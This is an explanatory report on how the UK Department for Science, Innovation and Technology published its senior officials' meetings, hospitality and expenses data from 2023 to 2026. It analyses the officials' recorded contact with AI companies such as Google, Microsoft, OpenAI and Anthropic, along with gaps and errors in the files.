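# Senior officials' meetings and hospitality at the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and their contact with AI companies

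## Who had to report, what they reported and when

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was the UK government department for science, digital and AI policy from February 2023 until July 2026. Like other central departments, it published three files each quarter about its senior civil servants: the outside organisations they met, the hospitality they accepted and the expenses they claimed. A parallel set covered its ministers. DSIT also housed the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced AI models, so AI companies had reason to seek contact with its officials. The files are one of the few routine public records of that contact. Their completeness depends on reporting rules that changed while the department existed.

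A permanent secretary heads the civil servants in each department. Directors general rank directly below, then directors, then deputy directors. Sarah Munby was DSIT's permanent secretary from the start. On 30 June 2025 the UK government announced in *New Permanent Secretary at Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* that Emran Mian would replace her. Mian had been director general for digital technologies and telecoms since July 2023, according to his official DSIT biography, *Emran Mian*. That job covered AI research and business, data, cyber security and online safety.

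Two other relevant directors general were Ollie Ilott and Emily Middleton. Ilott, the founding director of the AI Security Institute, became interim director general for AI in August 2025, responsible for the institute and "AI opportunities" (DSIT, *Ollie Ilott*). Middleton was interim director general for digital transformation and co-led the Government Digital Service, which builds online public services (Markson, 2026, *DCMS perm sec Susannah Storey becomes head of digital and data profession*). DSIT (2023) included Angela McLean's meetings with its own because her post as Government Chief Scientific Adviser ranks with the permanent secretaries, although she served the whole government.

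### Three files, two lists of people

The Cabinet Office's guidance *Senior Officials' business expenses, hospitality received and meetings with external organisations* (current version dated 2 April 2024) requires all departments to use the same three spreadsheets. The meetings spreadsheet covers fewer people than the other two.

| File | Whose entries | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | Permanent secretaries, directors general, finance directors, commercial directors, and directors who answer for a project in the Government's Major Projects Portfolio | Official's name; date; counterparty; purpose |
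| Hospitality | Everyone at SCS2 grade or above | Official's name; date; provider; type; whether a guest came too |
| Expenses | Everyone at SCS2 grade or above | Official's name; start and end dates; purpose; destination; mode and class of transport; sub-totals for transport, for accommodation and meals, and for other costs; total |

SCS2 is the director grade of the Senior Civil Service, and "SCS2+" means directors and everyone above them. An official with nothing to declare for a quarter still gets a row, marked "Nil Return", so readers can distinguish them from an official who was left out of the data.

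No column gives the official's post, so a reader has to find out elsewhere that Mian ran digital policy. The hospitality file has no column for the value of a dinner or a ticket. The meetings file does not record how long a meeting lasted or which other officials attended.

The difference between the two lists of people matters particularly for AI. While Ilott was a director, before August 2025, DSIT had to list a company dinner he accepted in the hospitality file, and it later added one such entry for April 2025. It had to list a meeting he held with the same company in the meetings file only if he was also responsible for a major project.

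The official wording is not entirely consistent about which officials must report meetings. In April 2024 the Cabinet Office added the word "meetings" to a general sentence about what SCS2+ officials must declare, which, read literally, covers every director. The next paragraph and the detailed annex keep to the shorter list. A misplaced full stop on DSIT's release pages also makes it look as if all directors are covered. In practice departments have used the shorter list. In its response to a review of lobbying, the anti-corruption charity Spotlight on Corruption (2026) described the releases as covering directors general and only some directors.

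### What counts as a meeting

Under the guidance, departments must report any meeting an official holds in an official capacity with a company, group or person outside government. Video meetings count, and so do phone calls that replace a formal meeting or take the form of one. For doubtful cases, the Cabinet Office suggests asking whether the official and the outsider discussed government business or policy, and whether anyone used government resources to arrange the meeting. The guidance does not mention chance encounters, but for these the answer to the second question would probably be no.

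Departments name organisations but not their representatives, unless those representatives are senior media figures. They should list every organisation at a roundtable, but where that is impractical they may use a collective description such as "roundtable with UK broadband providers". A company can therefore take part in a properly reported meeting without being named.

The purpose column should give the main topics and the area of policy, and the Cabinet Office tells departments to avoid phrases such as "introductory meeting". DSIT did not follow this guidance at first. In its file for January to March 2024, the first under the new rules, DSIT (2024) described all of Mian's meetings, including those with Octopus Energy and OpenAI, as a "discussion on government digital and technology policy priorities". It listed another director general's meeting with the accountancy firm PwC as a "catch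 up meeting".

Some contact stays out of the files altogether:

- Meetings with other government departments and their agencies, with parliamentarians acting as such, or with devolved or foreign governments do not count unless an outside organisation was also in the room. Meetings with the wider public sector, such as local councils, schools and NHS providers, do count.
- Meetings about services that a supplier already provides under contract do not count either. A conversation with the same supplier about wider industry trends does, which leaves the department to draw the line for a technology company that both sells to government and lobbies it.
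- For visits, speeches, conferences and receptions the department decides case by case. It should report them if the official came away with attendees' views on government business.
- Departments leave out information whose disclosure would engage an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act 2000, the law that gives the public access to official documents. The guidance points to the sections on security bodies, national security, defence, policy-making, the conduct of public affairs and commercial interests.

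The last of these grounds is the broadest. Policy-making and commercial interests could cover many conversations with an AI company, and a department that withholds a meeting on those grounds does not have to mention it in the file. But the guidance asks departments to consider first whether a carefully worded entry would be enough.

An official who attends a meeting with a minister is not exempt from reporting it. When people from two departments attend the same meeting, their private offices should agree on the purpose and the list of attendees so that the entries match. One meeting can therefore appear in more than one file, so adding up officials' and ministers' meetings may count it twice.

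### The reform of 2023 and the AI Safety Summit

Until the end of 2023, the meetings files covered permanent secretaries but nobody below that rank. The pressure to widen them came mostly from the Committee on Standards in Public Life, an independent body that advises the prime minister on ethics. In *Standards Matter 2*, the committee called for the files to be published monthly and to include meetings held by senior civil servants below permanent secretary. In its full report of November 2021, it recommended including directors general and all directors. It later published this recommendation alongside the government's response in *Upholding Standards in Public Life, November 2021* (Committee on Standards in Public Life, 2023).

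The Cabinet Office did not answer until July 2023, when it agreed in part. In *Strengthening Ethics and Integrity in Central Government* (2023), it agreed to extend the reporting requirement to directors general, finance and commercial directors, and the directors responsible for major projects, because it considered lobbyists most likely to approach people in those roles. Other directors would still not have to report. Monthly publication would have to wait for a single database of all departments' returns. Scheduled phone calls and virtual meetings would have to be reported, but letters, emails, WhatsApp messages and impromptu calls would not.

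On messages, the government reasoned that an informal approach that secured official time should lead to a diary appointment and so be recorded anyway. Spotlight on Corruption's *Briefing* (2023) objected that lobbying outside the diary would remain undisclosed even where it shaped policy. The objection seems right on this point, because the government's argument does not cover approaches that succeed by message alone, without a meeting.

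The new guidance came out on 14 December 2023 and applied from the January to March 2024 returns. The accompanying publishing template, the Cabinet Office's *How to publish senior officials' business expenses, hospitality and meetings* (2023), still described the meetings data as covering only the permanent secretary. The Cabinet Office revised it in April 2024 to match the guidance. DSIT's last file under the old rules has entries for two people, Munby and McLean, while its first under the new rules lists eleven, four of them with nil returns.

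All this came too late for the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted for governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. DSIT (2023) listed 12 entries for July to September of that year and DSIT (2024) listed 14 for October to December, all for Munby or McLean. Of these 26 entries, 17 predate the summit, and only one of those involves an AI developer. It records that Munby attended a Google event called Curiosity Gardens on 3 July. The only entry that mentions the summit is for Munby's meeting with the pharmaceutical company GSK on 10 October. On the summit's second day, McLean met Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

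Mian had held the digital technologies post since July 2023, but has no entries before January 2024, when the rules first applied to directors general. His first reported quarter includes Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. DSIT's officials very probably spoke to such companies while preparing the summit, but the department did not have to list those talks unless Munby or McLean took part. The small number of entries for 2023 is therefore very weak evidence of how much contact there was.

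### Publication dates

Departments' returns are due within three months of the end of each quarter, so the January to March return is due by the end of June. Departments send a draft to the Cabinet Office within the first month, the permanent secretary clears the final version, and the prime minister's office sets the publication slot. The government first set a target, of 90 days, in a written statement of 14 December 2023, available as Parallel Parliament's *Government Transparency and Accountability* (2023).

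DSIT's own returns begin with July to September 2023. Data for the department's earlier months is in the files of its predecessor, the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS). The last of these files came out on 19 October 2023, eight months after BEIS stopped operating (BEIS, 2023). From then on, DSIT uploaded its meetings files to data.gov.uk, the government's open-data portal, on the following dates.

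| Quarter | Uploaded | Days after quarter's end |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2023 | 15 December 2023 | 76 |
| October to December 2023 | 22 March 2024 | 82 |
| January to March 2024 | 29 August 2024 | 151 |
| April to June 2024 | 29 November 2024 | 152 |
| July to September 2024 | 12 February 2025 | 135 |
| October to December 2024 | 28 March 2025 | 87 |
| January to March 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 88 |
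| April to June 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 91 |
| July to September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 77 |
| October to December 2025 | 24 March 2026 | 83 |
| January to March 2026 | 8 July 2026 | 99 |

Only the first three returns under the wider rules were significantly late. The July 2024 general election and the extra work of collecting more people's diaries may each explain some of the delay. DSIT took nearly eight months to publish meetings that officials held in early January 2024. It then met the deadline for five quarters in a row. The final return looks eight days late on the portal, but returns can appear earlier on the main government website. DSIT (2025) published the April to June 2025 return on that website on 25 September, four days before it was uploaded to the portal.

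DSIT sometimes replaced files after publishing them. DSIT (2024) replaced the first of the wider meetings files after a week, on 5 September, with a more detailed version. It replaced the expenses and hospitality files for January to March 2025 on 15 June 2026, almost a year after publishing them, and gave no reason beyond "file attachment updated". Two people who counted the same quarter at different times could therefore get different totals even if both counted correctly.

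### Abolition and the last returns

On 22 July 2026, two weeks after that final upload, the new government of Andy Burnham announced that it was breaking DSIT up. In *Machinery of Government changes*, the UK government divided the work among three departments:

- The Cabinet Office took AI strategy, the adoption of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute.
- The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, which had lost the digital brief in 2023, got much of it back: telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service.
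- Science and innovation went to the business department, which became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

No returns appear to have been published for DSIT's last months, under its own name or a successor's. The return for April to June 2026 was due at the end of September, and the one covering the first three weeks of July is due at the end of December. In August, the portal's list of officials' files still ended at March 2026, as did DSIT's list of ministers' files in September, but both dates are before the first deadline.

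The government's fact sheet on the changes does not specify who should publish the returns for the missing months. When BEIS was broken up, its successors went on reporting under the old name for the rest of the half-year. If the government does the same again, the missing months will appear as DSIT files; otherwise, they may be spread across three departments' returns. Later meetings with AI companies will be spread across those returns in any case. Meetings about AI strategy or model testing should appear in the Cabinet Office's returns, and those about online safety or government's own digital services in the culture department's.

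## AI companies in the meetings files

DSIT's meetings files for July 2023 to December 2025 contain 59 rows involving at least one AI developer, which here means OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (including its AI laboratory DeepMind), Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, Cohere or Mistral. Some rows list several, so counting each company separately gives 66 mentions. The table breaks down 65 of these by quarter and official. The remaining mention is Cohere's only one, in one of Emran Mian's rows for September 2025. xAI and Mistral never appear. The counts cover every official in the files but exclude the last file DSIT published, for January to March 2026.

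| Quarter | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | Meta | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Sep 2023 | 0 | 0 | Munby 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Oct–Dec 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jan–Mar 2024 | Mian 1 | 0 | McLean 1 | Mian 1 | Mian 1 | 0 |
| Apr–Jun 2024 | 0 | 0 | McLean 1, Mian 1 | Mian 1 | McLean 1 | 0 |
| Jul–Sep 2024 | Mian 2 | Mian 1 | Mian 2 | Mian 4 | Mian 4 | Mian 5 |
| Oct–Dec 2024 | 0 | Middleton 1 | Mian 2, Middleton 2, Connolly 1, Smith 1 | Mian 2, Smith 1 | Mian 1 | Mian 2, Connolly 1 |
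| Jan–Mar 2025 | 0 | 0 | Smith 2 | Mian 1, Smith 1 | 0 | Mian 1, Smith 1 |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | 0 | 0 | Smith 2, McLean 1 | Smith 1 | Mian 1 | Smith 2, Mian 1, Connolly 1 |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Mian 1, Connolly 1 | Connolly 2, Mian 1 | Connolly 2 |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | 0 | 0 | Mian 1 | 0 | 0 | Smith 1 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 18 | 14 | 11 | 17 |

The table counts Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, under Amazon, and Google Cloud under Google. It leaves out YouTube and the driverless-car company Waymo, which share a parent company with Google, and the social network X, which xAI bought in 2025.

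The figures for Google are minimums. In text copies of the files, 27 rows show no counterparty, apparently because the copying drops certain names. Many of these rows are probably Google's, because "Google" never appears alone as a counterparty in the copies, only in a list or a longer name such as "Google Cloud". The table includes the four rows that other evidence ties to the company. Three mention Google in the purpose column. The fourth records Emily Middleton's introductory chat about AI on 19 November 2024. *DSIT officials met with Google, Anthropic to discuss AI in public services*, a story on the technology news site UKTN, names Google as the other party. Another row with no counterparty is about Pinterest, so the remaining 22 can't be assumed to be Google's.

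UKTN counted at least eight meetings with Google in October to December 2024, more than with any other company. DSIT's file for that quarter (DSIT, 2025) lists Google or DeepMind in three rows and gives no counterparty in five more. Three of those five are among the four just described, and the other two are Mian's. If Mian's two were also with Google, the total is eight. Google's ranking is less certain, because two of the eight are roundtables, and if roundtables count, BT also has eight rows that quarter, or nine with its network subsidiary Openreach.

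The number of rows per meeting varies. DSIT spread a quantum computing roundtable on 5 November 2024 over 21 rows, one for each participant, with one participant entered twice, but recorded a discussion with Google, Amazon, Meta and five other organisations on 17 December in a single row. Some rows that name an AI developer are not about AI. For example, two of Sarah Connolly's four Amazon rows concern Kuiper, the company's satellite internet project.

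### Who met the developers

Mian accounts for 34 of the 66 mentions from his time as director general for digital technologies. Of these, 18 date from July to September 2024, the new Labour government's first three months, when no other DSIT official reported meeting an AI developer.

Sarah Munby, the permanent secretary above him, has 44 rows between July 2023 and June 2025. Google, whose event she attended in July 2023, is the only one of the nine developers in those rows, although her last row doesn't name the other party. DSIT also listed a meeting with IBM on 28 February 2024 about a tool for tracking the department's risks and projects, and one with the Chinese company Tencent the next day about "upcoming AI priorities". She met IBM again that September to hear how it could help DSIT. IBM and Tencent both build AI models, but neither is among the nine.

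Some of DeepMind's contact was with Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. They discussed AI in January 2024, and DSIT (2024) recorded a "language model demonstration" on 23 April in its next file. In April 2025 she met DeepMind and the investment firm LocalGlobe about science funding.

David Smith, the National Technology Adviser, accounts for 12 mentions. All five of his Google rows are roundtables, one of them about recycling critical minerals. His Amazon rows are more specific. DSIT (2025) records that he met Amazon Web Services twice, in April and May 2025, about the National Data Library, a government plan to make public-sector data easier to use. DSIT reported the April meeting although it covered "current and potential" support from the company, a subject that borders on procurement.

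Mian met AI developers less often after he became permanent secretary. As director general he had 175 rows in the files, 28 of which involved a developer. For July to December 2025 he had 73, four of which involved one: Microsoft in August, Meta on 17 September, Cohere on 19 September and the chief operating officer of Google Cloud in November. He spent much of his time with smaller British companies instead. For the last quarter of 2025, DSIT (2026) listed ten meetings about "company strategy and growth potential", with businesses whose products range from satellites to surgical robots. Connolly seems to have taken over some of his former contacts. Most of her earlier rows are about telecoms, but in July to September 2025 she met Amazon and Meta twice each and Microsoft once.

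Cohere appears in the files as a participant in a "British Founders Roundtable" on 19 September 2025, held to discuss the technology partnership between the UK and the US. DSIT (2025) listed the other participants as "David Sacks (Craft Ventures)", Synthesia, ElevenLabs, Graphcore, Nscale and Faculty. Sacks co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures, but at the time he was also President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. A separate row for Craft Ventures on the same day gives the purpose as "Engagement post State visit". A reader who did not know about his White House job could take both rows for meetings with an investor.

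### Suppliers of data, chips and applications

Most of the companies at that roundtable sell chips, computing capacity or applications, so they are not AI developers in the sense used here. DSIT officials met several such companies more often than they met OpenAI or Anthropic.

Faculty, a London company that builds AI systems for clients, appears in eight rows, more than OpenAI and Anthropic combined, although one is a duplicate. Four officials met the company. Middleton discussed "project work" with it in August 2024. In May 2025 they met again to discuss its work on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, and how government could deploy them more widely. Christine Bellamy of the Government Digital Service met Faculty the same day about the service's AI plans. McLean discussed risk modelling with the company in August 2025. Mian met it three times, once to prepare its chief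 executive's presentation at an away day.

McLean met Scale AI during the AI Safety Summit, and Mian met the company in September 2024 and January 2025. Mian also met the data-centre company Nscale three times between May and September 2025, and one of these meetings included the investor Brookfield. Mian met the chip designers SambaNova and Nvidia in 2024 and Fractile, a British chip start-up, in April 2025. Smith met Fractile that June. Oliver Ilott, then interim director general for AI, met the chip designer Graphcore two days before the founders' roundtable.

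### 17 July 2024

In the King's Speech on 17 July 2024, the new government said it would seek to place legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models. It listed bills on data and cyber security, both within Mian's brief, but no AI bill for that session.

DSIT (2025) lists seven entries for Mian on the same day. They name Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the innovation charity Nesta, and one entry names no organisation. All seven give the purpose as "Stakeholder engagement".

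The choice of companies suggests a connection with AI legislation. Eight days earlier Mian had met Apple, Amazon, Meta and one counterparty whose name is missing. On the 17th Apple was absent, and Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were there instead. A law on the most powerful models would affect these companies. The 17th is also the only day Mian reported meeting Anthropic.

Other details weaken the case. Nesta does not develop such models. Mian also had seven rows on 22 January 2024, with organisations as different as Octopus Energy, Microsoft and Universal Music Group. His office may have booked short calls in batches, or entered several days' calls under one date.

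The rows do not record who requested the conversations or what time they took place, so they could have come before or after the speech. DSIT put Mian's roundtable of 14 August in a single row, which makes seven separate conversations on 17 July more likely than one joint call, but the department's recording practice varied too much to be sure. If the conversations were about the speech, Mian was more likely explaining the government's plans than taking requests about the wording, since the text was final by then. Invitations or notes obtained under the Freedom of Information Act might answer these questions. From the rows alone, a briefing about the speech is a reasonable guess, and there is no evidence that any company influenced the speech.

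### The purpose column

The problem with 17 July is typical of Mian's entries. He has 142 rows from January 2024 to March 2025, and 133 of them use one of two stock phrases. All 19 rows from January to March 2024 use the one about "policy priorities". DSIT then switched to "Stakeholder engagement", which it used for meetings with OpenAI, Vodafone and Universities UK.

The nine exceptions all fall in October to December 2024. They include a meeting with the publisher RELX about copyright and AI, and a Microsoft event for government leaders where the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke. Mian's meeting with DeepMind that quarter was still listed as "Stakeholder engagement". So were all his entries for January to March 2025, which DSIT (2025) published in June 2025 and which include meetings with Microsoft, Amazon and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

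DSIT could have described other officials' meetings in as much detail as Middleton's. It described her meeting with Anthropic on 12 December 2024 as "Discussions on Anthropic's work on agentic AI and its potential in public services", which identifies the product, the possible customer and a reason for the company's interest. UKTN reported the subjects of three meetings, all of them Middleton's. Mian met Google's DeepMind in the same quarter, but the file contains no information about what they discussed.

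The purposes listed for Mian's meetings became more detailed from the quarter starting in April 2025, though not in every case. A meeting with Fractile was listed as a "Discussion on compute", and one with X as a "Discussion on online safety". The least informative purpose that quarter, "Broad check-in", was listed for meetings with Amazon, Meta and Apple, and for three rows that named no counterparty. Later entries are more specific. In August 2025, for example, Mian and Microsoft discussed "AI opportunities, regulation and cross-government issues".

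DSIT reported seven meetings for Ilott's first two months in charge of AI, August and September 2025, including meetings with Graphcore, Cisco and the investment firm Sequoia Capital. It gave the purpose of all seven as "Stakeholder Engagement", so the entries do not show what was discussed.

### Wrong dates and missing officials

Some errors in the files change the counts. The largest is in the file for January to March 2025, where DSIT listed 14 meetings for Middleton, all from August and September 2024. Thirteen of these, including the duplicated Faculty meeting, had already appeared in the file for that quarter, so anyone who adds up the files without checking dates will count them twice. The error also leaves no record of whom Middleton met in the first three months of 2025.

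In two later quarters DSIT left out officials altogether:

- July to September 2025 has no row and no nil return for Middleton, who reappears in the next file.
- October to December 2025 has neither for Ilott or Connolly. Between them they had met Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Graphcore in the previous quarter.

DSIT entered nil returns for other people in both files, so a blank does not mean that an official still in post had no meetings.

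The files also contain smaller mistakes in dates. DSIT put Mian's meeting of 12 September 2024 in the file for April to June. The file for October to December 2024, published in March 2025, dates one of McLean's calls 28 October 2025. Mian's last meeting with Amazon in the summer of 2024 is listed on a Saturday, which is possible but odd. These problems don't change the table much, but they are another reason not to rely on a single date.

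DSIT does not appear to have corrected the meetings files for the first half of 2025, although it revised other files from the same releases. For April to June, it logged a change only to the hospitality file. In June 2026 it replaced two of the January to March files but listed no new version of the meetings file, so that file still includes Middleton's old meetings.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025

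OpenAI last appears in the files on 13 September 2024 and Anthropic on 12 December 2024. Neither company appears in any of the four files for 2025. Converting the files to text is unlikely to have dropped their names, because both names appear in the text copies of the 2024 files.

The government signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI in July. Officials must have worked on both, so DSIT very probably had contact with the two companies. Their absence from the meetings files could mean that the officials whose meetings are reported did not hold these meetings themselves.

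That explanation is plausible for much of the year. Most of the AI Security Institute's staff are too junior to report meetings, and Ilott was only a director until August 2025. Neither company appears in the seven rows after Ilott's promotion, although one of those rows lists no counterparty. But Mian met OpenAI three times and Anthropic once in 2024, when the institute was already at work, so its existence did not stop the companies from meeting senior officials.

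Some of the contact could have taken place in meetings led by ministers, but senior officials who attend those meetings must report them too. Middleton's row for 11 December 2024, for example, records a meeting with a minister and the software company Oracle. Ministers' meetings would therefore explain why the contact is missing from these files only if the officials who attended were more junior, or if DSIT failed to enter the meetings. The department could also have withheld entries under a freedom of information exemption.

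Incomplete returns are a serious possibility in three of the four quarters. Middleton, the last official to report a meeting with Anthropic, has no usable entries for January to March or July to September. Ilott, whose job was AI, has none for October to December. Only April to June has no obvious gap, with entries for Mian, Munby, Middleton and Connolly. Contact through more junior staff is the best explanation for the absence in that quarter, but missing entries would explain it just as well in the other three.

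## Hospitality and travel

The hospitality and expenses files cover every director, so they can include contact with AI companies that is missing from the meetings files. In October 2024, for example, two officials travelled to Google events, one in Paris and one in San Francisco. Neither is among the officials who reported meeting Google that quarter.

In these files, hospitality means something, usually a meal, that an official receives from a person or organisation outside government. Hospitality that officials give to others goes in the expenses file, in the column for other costs. DSIT (2025) listed £19.30 there for US visitors to a departmental meeting in October 2024.

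A hospitality row contains few details. One row in DSIT's file for October to December 2024 shows that the Royal Society provided a dinner for Adam Jackson on 11 November and that he brought no guest. It does not give the venue, the other diners, the reason for the invitation or the value. DSIT did publish values for special advisers, the political appointees who work for ministers. For July to September 2024, it gave values of £28.75 for one adviser's lunch with the communications firm Powerscourt and £200 for a Netflix reception that another adviser attended with a guest.

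### Which file a dinner belongs in

A director's dinner can belong in the hospitality file, depending on who paid, and in the meetings file, depending on what was discussed and the director's post. If a company bought Mian dinner and they discussed policy, DSIT should have entered it in both files. If DSIT paid for Mian's meal, the dinner belonged only in the meetings file. For most directors, a dinner bought by a company would appear only in the hospitality file, and if the director paid their own share, the same conversation could go unrecorded in both files.

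DSIT recorded even the same kind of dinner in different ways. Alexandra Jones, a director general, regularly dined with the board of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds research. BEIS listed a UKRI dinner in May 2023 as hospitality, at a time when directors general did not report meetings. DSIT listed the dinners of January and March 2024 as meetings. It entered the dinner of 12 November 2024 twice in the hospitality file and listed Jones's £479.50 travel costs for it in the expenses file.

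Meals also appear in the meetings files. These list the annual dinner of the aerospace trade body ADS in January 2024, for which David Smith claimed a £21.90 taxi fare, and a Royal Society dinner that April, listed for Smith. They also list a breakfast briefing that the consultancy Flint Global held for Emily Middleton's digital project in October.

Mian's entry for 11 November 2024 is harder to classify. DSIT listed it in the meetings file as a meeting with the video-call company Zoom, and gave the purpose as "Dinner hosted by Emran Mian and Zoom". If Zoom paid, Mian accepted hospitality, and the dinner also belongs in the hospitality file. If DSIT paid a share, the department gave hospitality. Mian's expenses for the quarter include only a trip to Milton Keynes and one to the United States, which makes it more likely that Zoom paid, although the department could have used another budget.

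Treating the dinner as a meeting seems reasonable, because Mian co-hosted it. But there were presumably other guests, and DSIT named none of them, so readers can't tell which other companies dined with the head of digital policy.

### Scale AI and IBM

The clearest examples of hospitality from AI companies date from January to March 2024. UKTN's *IBM, Scale AI, Deep Science Ventures* reported that DSIT officials had dinner with Scale AI, dinner with the London investment firm Deep Science Ventures and lunch with IBM. UKTN did not name the officials or give exact dates.

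The meetings file for the quarter lists a "general innovation discussion" between Smith and Deep Science Ventures on 20 March, and a meeting with IBM a week later to introduce his role. DSIT did not describe either of these, or Sarah Munby's February meeting with IBM, as a meal. DSIT (2024) also recorded that Hannah Boardman claimed £19.10 for travel to IBM's Hursley site, near Winchester, on 22 February. The IBM lunch could also have taken place during that visit, but nothing confirms this.

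Scale AI does not appear in that quarter's meetings file. UKTN probably found the dinner in the hospitality file, which has a column for the type of meal. The most likely explanation is that the guest was a director who did not have to report meetings, but DSIT may have considered the dinner purely social or simply left it out. Someone who searched only the meetings file would conclude that DSIT had no reportable contact with Scale AI between McLean's meeting in November 2023 and Mian's in September 2024.

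### How common such meals were

The government's data portal previews the first four rows of each hospitality file. The previews for April to June 2023 (published by BEIS), July to September 2024 and October to December 2024 contain eight entries and four nil returns. All eight entries are dinners, and no company provided any of them:

| Provider | Entries |
|---|---|
| Universities and university policy forums | 4 |
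| UKRI | 3, including the duplicate |
| Royal Society | 1 |

The previews are a poor sample because the rows run alphabetically by first name. All the entries belong to Adam Jackson, Alexandra Jones and Alison Campbell, who worked on research and technology transfer, so one would expect their hosts to be universities and academies. AI companies could make up a much larger share of the hosts for officials such as Mian and Ollie Ilott, but the previews are too limited to estimate that share. They also contain further signs of careless data entry, such as the date DSIT gave to one of Jones's nil returns in the file for July to September 2024.

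Some kinds of hospitality may also go mainly to special advisers rather than officials. *Levelling the playing field* (Spotlight on Corruption, 2025) found that special advisers received 68% of all event-related hospitality in the six departments it covered. If DSIT followed the same pattern, most invitations to company receptions and performances would be in the advisers' files.

### Two trips to Google

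UKTN reported that a DSIT official flew to meet Google in October 2024 for a dinner and a "strategic dialogue". The official was Talitha Rowland. DSIT's expenses file lists a trip to San Francisco from 6 to 8 October for a "Google Strategic Dialogue". The trip cost £6,341.83, of which £5,657.69 was for transport, including a business-class flight, and £684.14 for accommodation and meals.

The expenses row does not mention a dinner, so UKTN probably combined that row with an entry in the hospitality file. The public knows the exact cost of the journey, but not the cost of the dinner or the subject of the talks, which may not have been about AI. Rowland also went to a digital policy summit in Berlin that month and to a conference on misinformation in December 2025, which suggests an interest in online safety.

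A few days before Rowland's trip, Imran Shafi took the Eurostar to Paris for Google's Responsible AI Summit, at a cost of £235.16. He often travelled for talks on AI policy.

In five of DSIT's quarterly expenses files, covering October 2023 to June 2024, October to December 2024 and October to December 2025, only these two rows name any of the nine AI developers counted in the meetings files. The same files include Boardman's visit to IBM, which builds AI models but is not one of the nine. In the most recent of these files, DSIT (2026) entered a nil return for Ilott, then in charge of AI, and gave no AI company as the purpose of anyone else's travel.

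The expenses files also cover 2023, a year for which Mian has no meetings entries. DSIT (2024) recorded that he travelled to the AI Safety Summit on both of its days, and to Bletchley twice in the week before. It also recorded a £4,580 trip to an AI event in Washington that October. These records do not identify the companies Mian spoke to, but they confirm that he was closely involved in the summit.

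### San Francisco

Many AI companies have their headquarters in or near San Francisco. The same five expenses files record nine trips to the city. Two were for life sciences and biotechnology conferences, and the table lists the other seven.

| Official | Dates | Purpose given | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilott | 4 February to 7 March 2024 | RSA Conference (cyber security) | £10,714.39 |
| Shafi | 10 to 17 April 2024 | Engagement with US stakeholders ahead of AI Seoul Summit | £14,019.53 |
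| Ilott | 10 to 18 April 2024 | Overseas Stakeholder Visit | £10,079.69 |
| Rowland | 28 to 31 May 2024 | Stakeholder Visit | £7,745.89 |
| Rowland | 6 to 8 October 2024 | Google Strategic Dialogue | £6,341.83 |
| Mian | 22 to 25 October 2024 | Accompanying the secretary of state to meet US stakeholders | £13,799.62 |
| Ilott | 17 to 23 November 2024 | "A/W Information" | "?" |

The six trips with usable totals cost about £62,700, though Shafi, Mian and Ilott (on his first two trips) also visited other US cities. Shafi's total is the sum of the component costs, because the published total is wrong.

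Some of the seven trips may not have been visits to AI companies, since "stakeholder" could also mean a university, an investor or a state official. Ilott and Shafi left on the same day in April and both went to Washington as well, so they may have been on the same tour before the Seoul summit, where governments and AI companies met that May. Ilott's last trip was probably for the first meeting of the international network of AI safety institutes, held in San Francisco in November. "A/W" presumably stands for "awaiting".

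A freedom of information release suggests how much contact one of these rows can represent. Rosalind Campion, who worked on life sciences, flew to San Francisco in January 2024 for a healthcare conference run by the bank JP Morgan. According to DSIT's *Response* (2024), Campion had around 20 additional meetings with life sciences companies there. The meetings file does not cover Campion and lists none of these meetings. If Rowland's and Ilott's trips were similar, the word "stakeholder" in the expenses files covers dozens of meetings with companies.

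Mian's trip is different because he did have to report meetings, including those held alongside a minister. He travelled with Peter Kyle, the secretary of state, to Seattle and San Francisco. Amazon is based in Seattle, and Microsoft's headquarters are nearby. Yet the meetings file lists no meetings for Mian between a Microsoft event on 21 October and a meeting with Universities UK on 31 October. Meetings with foreign officials would not count, but it is hard to believe that a technology minister's delegation spent days in those two cities without meeting a company, so DSIT probably left some meetings out.

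### Errors and corrections

Some of the totals in the expenses files are wrong. DSIT (2024) gave the cost of Shafi's April tour as £1,401,953, although its components add up to £14,019.53, apparently because of a missing decimal point. In the same file, the total for Munby's journey to a technology event in London reads "CTM does not say how much", apparently a note to a colleague. For Ilott's November trip, DSIT printed a question mark and a transport cost of £187.56, far too little for a business-class flight to California.

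DSIT published a cost of £20,589.80 for Campion's trip, more than double the true cost of £9,507.91. The error emerged after someone asked for a breakdown and receipts on 5 September 2024. DSIT replied on 30 September that it had not deducted the refund for a cancelled ticket. It promised to correct the return shortly, but in July 2026 its list on the data portal still gave the file's original upload date, 29 August 2024.

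The correction most relevant to AI concerns Ilott. DSIT published its hospitality file for April to June 2025 on 25 September 2025, then republished it on 27 February 2026 to add hospitality that Ilott had accepted on 10 April 2025. When he accepted it, Ilott ran the AI Security Institute, so a meal from a company whose models the institute tests would raise a question about independence that a university dinner would not. He was still a director, so the hospitality file may have been the only place where the contact had to appear.

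DSIT's update note does not identify the provider or type of hospitality, and nothing in it connects the hospitality with an AI company. The republished file should include the provider's name. The department does not appear to have explained publicly how it found the omission. A request like the one about Campion or a routine internal check could have prompted the correction.

In June 2026, DSIT replaced the expenses and hospitality files for January to March 2025 without identifying which rows it had changed. The only way to find the changes is to compare the new files with saved copies of the old ones.

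Hospitality files downloaded from the portal instead of the main government website may be the versions from before the corrections, which lack Ilott's entry. In July 2026 the portal still showed the original upload dates for both corrected files, in June and September 2025. It listed the replaced expenses file separately, under "Supporting documents", with a date of 17 June 2026.

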